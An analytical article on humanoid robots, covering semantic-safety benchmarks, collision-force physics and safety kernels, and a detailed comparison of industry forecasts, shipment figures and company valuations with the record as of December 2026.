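Language models let robots recognise some dangers that older robots could not. A conventional controller can avoid a collision, but it can't recognise that bleach doesn't belong in a lunchbox, as a language model usually can. Google's ASIMOV benchmark tests whether models recognise dangerous instructions and situations, an ability researchers call semantic safety.

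Hansen and Xu report that in Google's more recent, related tests, Gemini Robotics ER 2 followed safety instructions and detected nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It could halt a humanoid when a person came close and let it resume only when the area was clear. Google also introduced a test of whether a model can safely supervise a VLA, which includes judging whether an action is physically feasible and asking a person when something is unclear.

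Gemini 4 Argon's 99.5 percent score for resisting disguised dangerous requests covers only a small part of the risk in a home, because most household accidents don't begin with a dangerous request. If somebody asks for a cup of tea, the danger is in how the robot carries the kettle. Halting near people is also harder to use in a flat than in a factory, because a robot that stopped whenever anybody was in the kitchen would be safe but couldn't help them cook.

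Zhang and colleagues stopped their real-robot trials of GPT-6 Astra after it damaged equipment. Their impression was that the model interpreted tasks more reliably than it carried them out safely. In simulation, it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block because it hadn't allowed for the obstacle, and it missed an object moving along a conveyor. In a home, a glass on a crowded table and a cat crossing the floor would present much the same problems. The risk to someone standing nearby is the same whether such failures come from a poor grasp of physics, poor vision or the control software, and the researchers can't tell how much each contributed.

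The researchers' software didn't guarantee a collision-free path to a reachable target, so the model could command a movement that the software allowed but that made the robot crash.

Limiting the harm from such a movement is a job for mechanics and fast control. Suppose part of an arm with an effective mass m hits something at speed v, and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k. The contact squeezes until it has absorbed all the energy of the movement, so the peak force is

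F = v × √(mk)

With an effective mass of 3 kilograms, a speed of 1 metre per second and a contact stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, the peak force of a collision is about 550 newtons, roughly the weight of a 56-kilogram person. Halving the speed halves the force, as does padding that makes the contact four times as soft. Both work whether or not the robot can identify what it has hit, so NEO's light body and soft knitted suit may do more for safety than its ability to converse.

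Slow pressing is a separate hazard because its force depends on the motors. An arm that can hold a 10-kilogram shopping bag can press on a trapped finger with about 100 newtons in the same position. Makers can lower the maximum force, but then the robot can't lift the bag.

Timing is another reason to keep the two jobs apart. If a model takes half a second to answer, a hand moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre in that time. A controller that checks the motors 1,000 times a second can react after the hand has moved a millimetre. Robotics 24/7's opinion article *Rethinking robotic safety* recommends combining intelligent perception with a "deterministic safety kernel", a small program with fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly. People can manipulate the instructions a language model receives, so those rules shouldn't depend on the model's judgement.

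Fixed limits on speed and force aren't enough. A 10-newton push that is harmless from a padded hand can cause a deep cut if the hand is holding a kitchen knife. The safety program must account for what the robot is holding, and a vision-language model is a good way to identify it. The model could then be allowed to lower the limits while the robot is holding a knife or a toddler is in the room, but not to raise them above the values that the engineers tested.

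## Predictions, sales and investment compared with the record

Executives, banks and researchers have made many predictions about humanoids, and those that name a date and a number are easy to check. A prediction that misses its date was false if nobody is close to what the speaker promised, and early if there is measurable progress towards it, such as a factory starting production. Without that requirement, anyone could excuse a failed forecast as early. Nobody can test a claim that leaves out the number, doesn't define a word like "useful", or names a date so distant that no result today could count against it.

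| Who and when | Claim | Date named | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla, 2025 | Several thousand Optimus robots doing useful things | End of 2025 | False |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | About 50,000 Optimus robots in a year | End of 2026 | Early |
| Elon Musk, January 2026 | Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | Not due, but slipping |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia, January 2026 | Humanoids with human-level ability | End of 2026 | Almost certainly false |
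| Counterpoint, January 2026 | 72% of new humanoids in logistics, manufacturing and car-making | 2027 | Not due, far off |
| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence, 2025 | Robots that run a household alone | About 2030 | Not due |
| Jonathan Hurst, Agility, 2026 | Robots doing useful work in homes | About 2036 | Not due |
| Morgan Stanley, 2025 | Nearly a billion humanoids | 2050 | Not testable yet |
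| Yann LeCun, January 2026 | No humanoid company knows how to make its robots smart enough to be useful | None | Not testable as worded |

### Musk's targets for Optimus

On Tesla's earnings call in January 2025, Musk said the company planned internally to build about 10,000 Optimus robots that year. He thought Tesla would probably miss that number but still make several thousand that did useful things. In March he told employees to expect about 5,000 in 2025 and roughly 50,000 in 2026.

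Tesla fell far short of even the lower target in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* gives the worldwide total, and Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that the same firm put Tesla's share at nearly 5 percent. That is about 800 robots, or a sixth of the target. The prediction that the robots would be useful was wrong too, since Musk admitted in January 2026 that Optimus wasn't yet doing a material amount of factory work.

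Tesla will almost certainly miss the 2026 target as well, since Counterpoint expects all makers worldwide combined to ship only a little over 50,000 robots. But it has made some progress. In the third quarter, Tesla started production on a dedicated line in Fremont, California, and it describes the robots made there as its first of production quality in its quarterly report, as quoted by 胡 (2026) in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*. The company hasn't said how many it has made, and 易 (2026), in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了*, notes that it published no orders or sales revenue for Optimus either.

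Tesla designed its Optimus line to make a million robots a year. On the October 2026 earnings call, Musk said it would take at least a year to reach that rate. According to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, Musk said Tesla must first fix the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability, including making sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. If robots did last only a month, a factory making a million a year could keep only about 83,000 running at a time.

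The plan to sell to the public has also changed. At Davos in January 2026, Musk expected public sales by the end of 2027. By October he spoke of deliveries to other companies around that date, starting with dangerous or repetitive industrial jobs, and 易 reports that investors shouldn't expect large-scale sales in 2027. In December he still expected a useful Optimus "at scale" in the last quarter of 2027, according to *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027* (Hale, 2026). He gave no number, so Tesla could claim success with either 5,000 robots or 500,000.

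Many of Tesla's first humanoids won't go to customers. Tesla has a fleet of cars that records training data but no such fleet of humanoids, so it plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots and have them practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. This is a sensible response to the data gap that Goldberg describes, but it means that higher production won't by itself be evidence that customers want the robot.

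### Human-level ability this year, a billion robots by 2050

Jensen Huang's prediction is the easiest to judge because its deadline is less than a month away. *Media Monitor*, summarising an October 2026 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's chief executive said in January that humanoids would reach human-level ability this year. They have surpassed it in sprinting but are nowhere near it in using their hands, as Google's trouble with screwing in light bulbs shows.

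Industrial arms had been outperforming people at welding for decades before Huang spoke, so if his prediction meant only that robots would match people at some tasks, it was already true when he made it. He also has a reason to be optimistic, because Nvidia sells computers to robot makers.

In spring 2025, Morgan Stanley forecast nearly a billion humanoids by 2050, in a market worth more than $5 trillion. It expected adoption to be fairly slow until the mid-2030s, so weak sales now would not be evidence against the forecast, and strong sales would be little evidence for it.

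If makers ship 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and each robot lasts ten years, shipments would have to grow at the same rate every year, about 44 percent, for 24 years to put a billion in use in 2050. In the last year, makers would ship more than 300 million robots. The world currently makes roughly 90 million cars and trucks a year. The required growth would be somewhat lower if the robots lasted 20 years, but humanoid makers haven't shown that theirs last five.

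Nearer forecasts are more useful because they can be checked sooner. The Shanghai government's *AgiBot gains lead in world humanoid robot uptrend* (2026) reports that the research firm Omdia expects annual shipments of 2.6 million humanoid robots by 2035. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 a year in China by 2030, according to a report republished by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

So far, short-term sales forecasts have tended to be too low. In April, TrendForce's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026* (2026) predicted that Chinese output would grow by at most 94 percent this year. In the first half of the year, shipments in China grew by 426 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC in IT之家's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). IDC has raised its forecast for 2030 from 510,000 robots to 750,000 within five months. Sales could exceed analysts'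 forecasts even though the robots can do less than executives predicted, because most buyers so far don't need the robot to do a job.

### How many humanoids, and who buys them

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoids there are. The main research firms give these figures:

| Research firm | 2025 | First half of 2026 | Forecast for all of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omdia | About 13,000 | – | – |
| Counterpoint | 16,000 | Over 22,000 | Over 50,000 |
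| IDC | Over 18,000 | Nearly 25,000 | – |
| Smart Analytics Global | – | 19,100 | About 60,000 |

*China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (Ngo, 2026) reports Omdia's count, and GDN Online reports the count by Smart Analytics Global, a Californian firm. A Chinese industry alliance gives a much higher figure, saying that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026).

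The firms even disagree about individual companies. For the market leader, Agibot of Shanghai, Counterpoint counts 9,700 robots in the half-year and Smart Analytics Global 8,400. Different definitions may explain part of the disagreement. IDC includes wheeled humanoids in its total as a separate category, while Unitree leaves wheeled two-armed robots out of its published sales. But the firms all agree that the market is growing very fast. Counterpoint counts another 16,000 robots shipped in the third quarter (Eastmoney, *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台*, 2026), as many as in all of 2025.

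What the buyers do with them is more important for judging the hype. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) divides up the first half of 2026 like this:

| Use | Share of shipments |
|---|---|
| Entertainment and performance, data production and research | Over 60% |
| Service and guidance, such as in shops | About 19% |
| Manufacturing | 13% |
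| Warehousing and logistics | 5% |

Manufacturing and logistics together took 18 percent, or about 4,000 robots. IDC has similar figures, with research and education, performances and government data-collection centres at 69 percent, down from 83.8 percent in 2025. Productive work is growing, but from a very low base, and in the third quarter most of the growth came from parks, shops and other public places.

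Smart Analytics Global has a very different figure, with "industrial and commercial" uses making up more than 70 percent of shipments, according to TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*. "Commercial" may include robots that greet shoppers as well as those that move boxes, which would explain some of the difference. I trust the more detailed breakdowns more, though none of the firms publishes enough for outsiders to check.

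Counterpoint's forecast for 2027 looks especially doubtful given these numbers. Counterpoint expected logistics, manufacturing and car-making to account for 72 percent of new installations that year. For that to happen, their combined share would have to quadruple from the first half of 2026.

Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories* (2026) reports that more than five million industrial robots are in use worldwide. Counterpoint counted about 54,000 humanoids in total in 2025 and the first nine months of 2026, or roughly one for every 93 industrial robots. The 4,000 that went into manufacturing and logistics in the first half of 2026 amount to one for every 1,250.

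Some of the demand also depends on buyers expecting humanoids to become useful. A government centre that buys 100 robots to record training data is investing in future robots, and a university laboratory often does the same. If progress stalled, these customers might stop buying long before factories started to buy.

Falling prices partly explain the sales. The average price of Unitree's humanoids fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to the company's prospectus, cited in eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Unitree's cheapest model, the R1 Air, starts at about $4,300, while comparable foreign robots cost from $30,000 to over $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. IDC values the nearly 25,000 robots shipped in the first half of 2026 at $740 million, or about $30,000 each. At these prices, a laboratory can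 buy a humanoid from its ordinary equipment budget, and an events company can rent one out for shows.

### Unitree, Agility and the bubble warning

Unitree shows that a company can make money from humanoids that do little productive work. Its revenue rose from 393 million yuan in 2024 to 1.70 billion in 2025, and it made a net profit of 278 million, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Gasgoo's *Unitree Wins IPO Approval as Robot Makers Face Tougher Profit Challenges* reports that humanoids brought in 868 million yuan, about half the total. Research and education accounted for 73.6 percent of humanoid revenue.

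In Unitree's first quarterly report as a listed company, revenue for the third quarter of 2026 rose 70 percent from a year earlier, but net profit fell 17 percent. Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026) calculates that the gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, fell from 58 percent in the first quarter to 51 percent in the third. Research and development spending was three and a half times its level a year earlier and reached 19 percent of revenue. Unitree says the increase went mainly to AI models for robots, computing power, research staff and new products. The company built its business on motors and motion control, and it is now spending on the part that language models are supposed to improve. Caixin's *宇树发布上市后首份财报 营收增速放缓、利润下降* (2026) reports that Unitree's robots are still used mainly in shows and research, not at scale in production.

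Investors are valuing Unitree as if it were a much bigger company. Unitree sold its shares at 150.80 yuan in August. The price peaked at 1,100 yuan and was 666 yuan on October 29, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%* (2026). At that price, the 404.5 million shares reported in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) are worth about 269 billion yuan ($40 billion), or roughly 115 times the company's revenue over the previous 12 months.

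If investors eventually valued Unitree at five times its revenue, still a generous multiple for a manufacturer, it would need annual revenue of about 54 billion yuan to be worth the same 269 billion. At the average 2025 price, that means selling more than 300,000 humanoids a year, or over 40 percent of IDC's global forecast for 2030. Unitree could reach that revenue with those sales, but only if prices stopped falling.

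Agility has a different business, since its customers rent Digit to do a job. Black reports that Agility has contracts worth $300 million for 1,000 robots over three years. The rent of $100,000 a year covers the $125,000 of materials in a fourth-generation Digit after 15 months, though Black sees a mismatch between the two figures. A robot that lasts the full three years brings in $300,000, which leaves $175,000 for assembly, repairs, support and research, so durability may decide whether the contracts make money. Agility is losing money as it expands, and its new factory can make 10,000 robots a year, ten times the number in those contracts.

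Agility puts its possible market in manufacturing and warehousing at $1 trillion. Such figures estimate what customers could spend if the product suited all of them, so poor sales cannot prove them wrong. The bank RBC estimates $9 trillion for 2050, nearly twice Morgan Stanley's figure, which shows how much these estimates depend on their assumptions.

In November 2025, China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of a bubble. It said that more than 150 Chinese companies were making humanoids, over half of them start-ups or newcomers from other industries, and that similar products could flood the market and squeeze out research.

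The sales boom since then doesn't refute the warning, because a few companies made most of the sales. According to Counterpoint, the top five makers accounted for 86 percent of shipments in the first half of 2026. If about 145 others shared the remaining 3,100 robots, they sold about 21 each in six months, which is too few to keep many of them in business for long. Financial markets have also become more cautious. Euronews reports that Chinese regulators have slowed a rush of stock market listings by humanoid companies, and that Boston Dynamics has shelved its own listing. A bubble in share prices wouldn't mean that the technology was worthless, though. The internet kept growing after many internet companies failed in 2000.

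### LeCun, Hurst and the optimists

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, said at Davos in January 2026 that none of the companies building humanoids had any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He thinks methods that succeeded with language don't work for robots, because text leaves out most of what a child learns by watching and handling things. In his view, a robot should instead learn to predict how the physical world will change. His company, AMI Labs, is developing models that make such predictions.

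Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of Agility, calls the idea that more training data will solve the problem fundamentally flawed. According to *Media Monitor*, Hurst also says that making a robot move like a person is much harder than making it look like one, and he expects useful work in homes to take another ten years. His doubts are notable because his company sells humanoids, although it sells them to warehouses and loses little if home robots come late.

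The founders of robot-model companies are far more hopeful. Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that five years was a reasonable median guess for when robots could run a household by themselves. GPT-6 Astra has since impressed researchers who have no such company to promote. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Williams it was "totally possible" for one large model to be very good at both reasoning and movement. Haoxiang You of Yale called Astra "not very useful" at present but said its abilities had shocked people. Zeyu Shen of Princeton doubts that Astra will take over robotics, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes.

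The results of autumn 2026 have weakened LeCun's claim that language methods don't carry over to robots. General-purpose models became much better at controlling robot arms between GPT-5.5 and Astra, which would be surprising if he were right. Astra's lead on open-ended instructions also counts against the view that robots can do only what their training data contain. Both points would be weaker if Astra's training included a lot of robot data.

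Hurst's objection to more data is also somewhat weaker now, since varied robot data clearly helped π0.7. Hurst's case on movement is still strong, because humanoids directed by a language model still need a separate controller for balance.

The optimists' timetables have held up less well than their methods. Musk's and Huang's dates were wrong, and Zhang's single model for reasoning and movement is still some way off, given Astra's trouble with fingers and walking. It is too early to judge Levine's estimate, which isn't due until 2030.

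LeCun and the optimists disagree most about whether the methods that taught robots to recognise a funnel will also fix the remaining failures, such as clumsy contact and slow reactions. The answer should come from tests on real hardware. If the top language model's success rate on RoboDojo's hardest physical tasks rose from about one in ten to eight or nine in ten within a year or two, at a useful speed and in rooms the robot had never seen, LeCun's position would be very hard to defend. If simulated scores kept rising while the hardware score hardly moved, his position would look much stronger than it does today.
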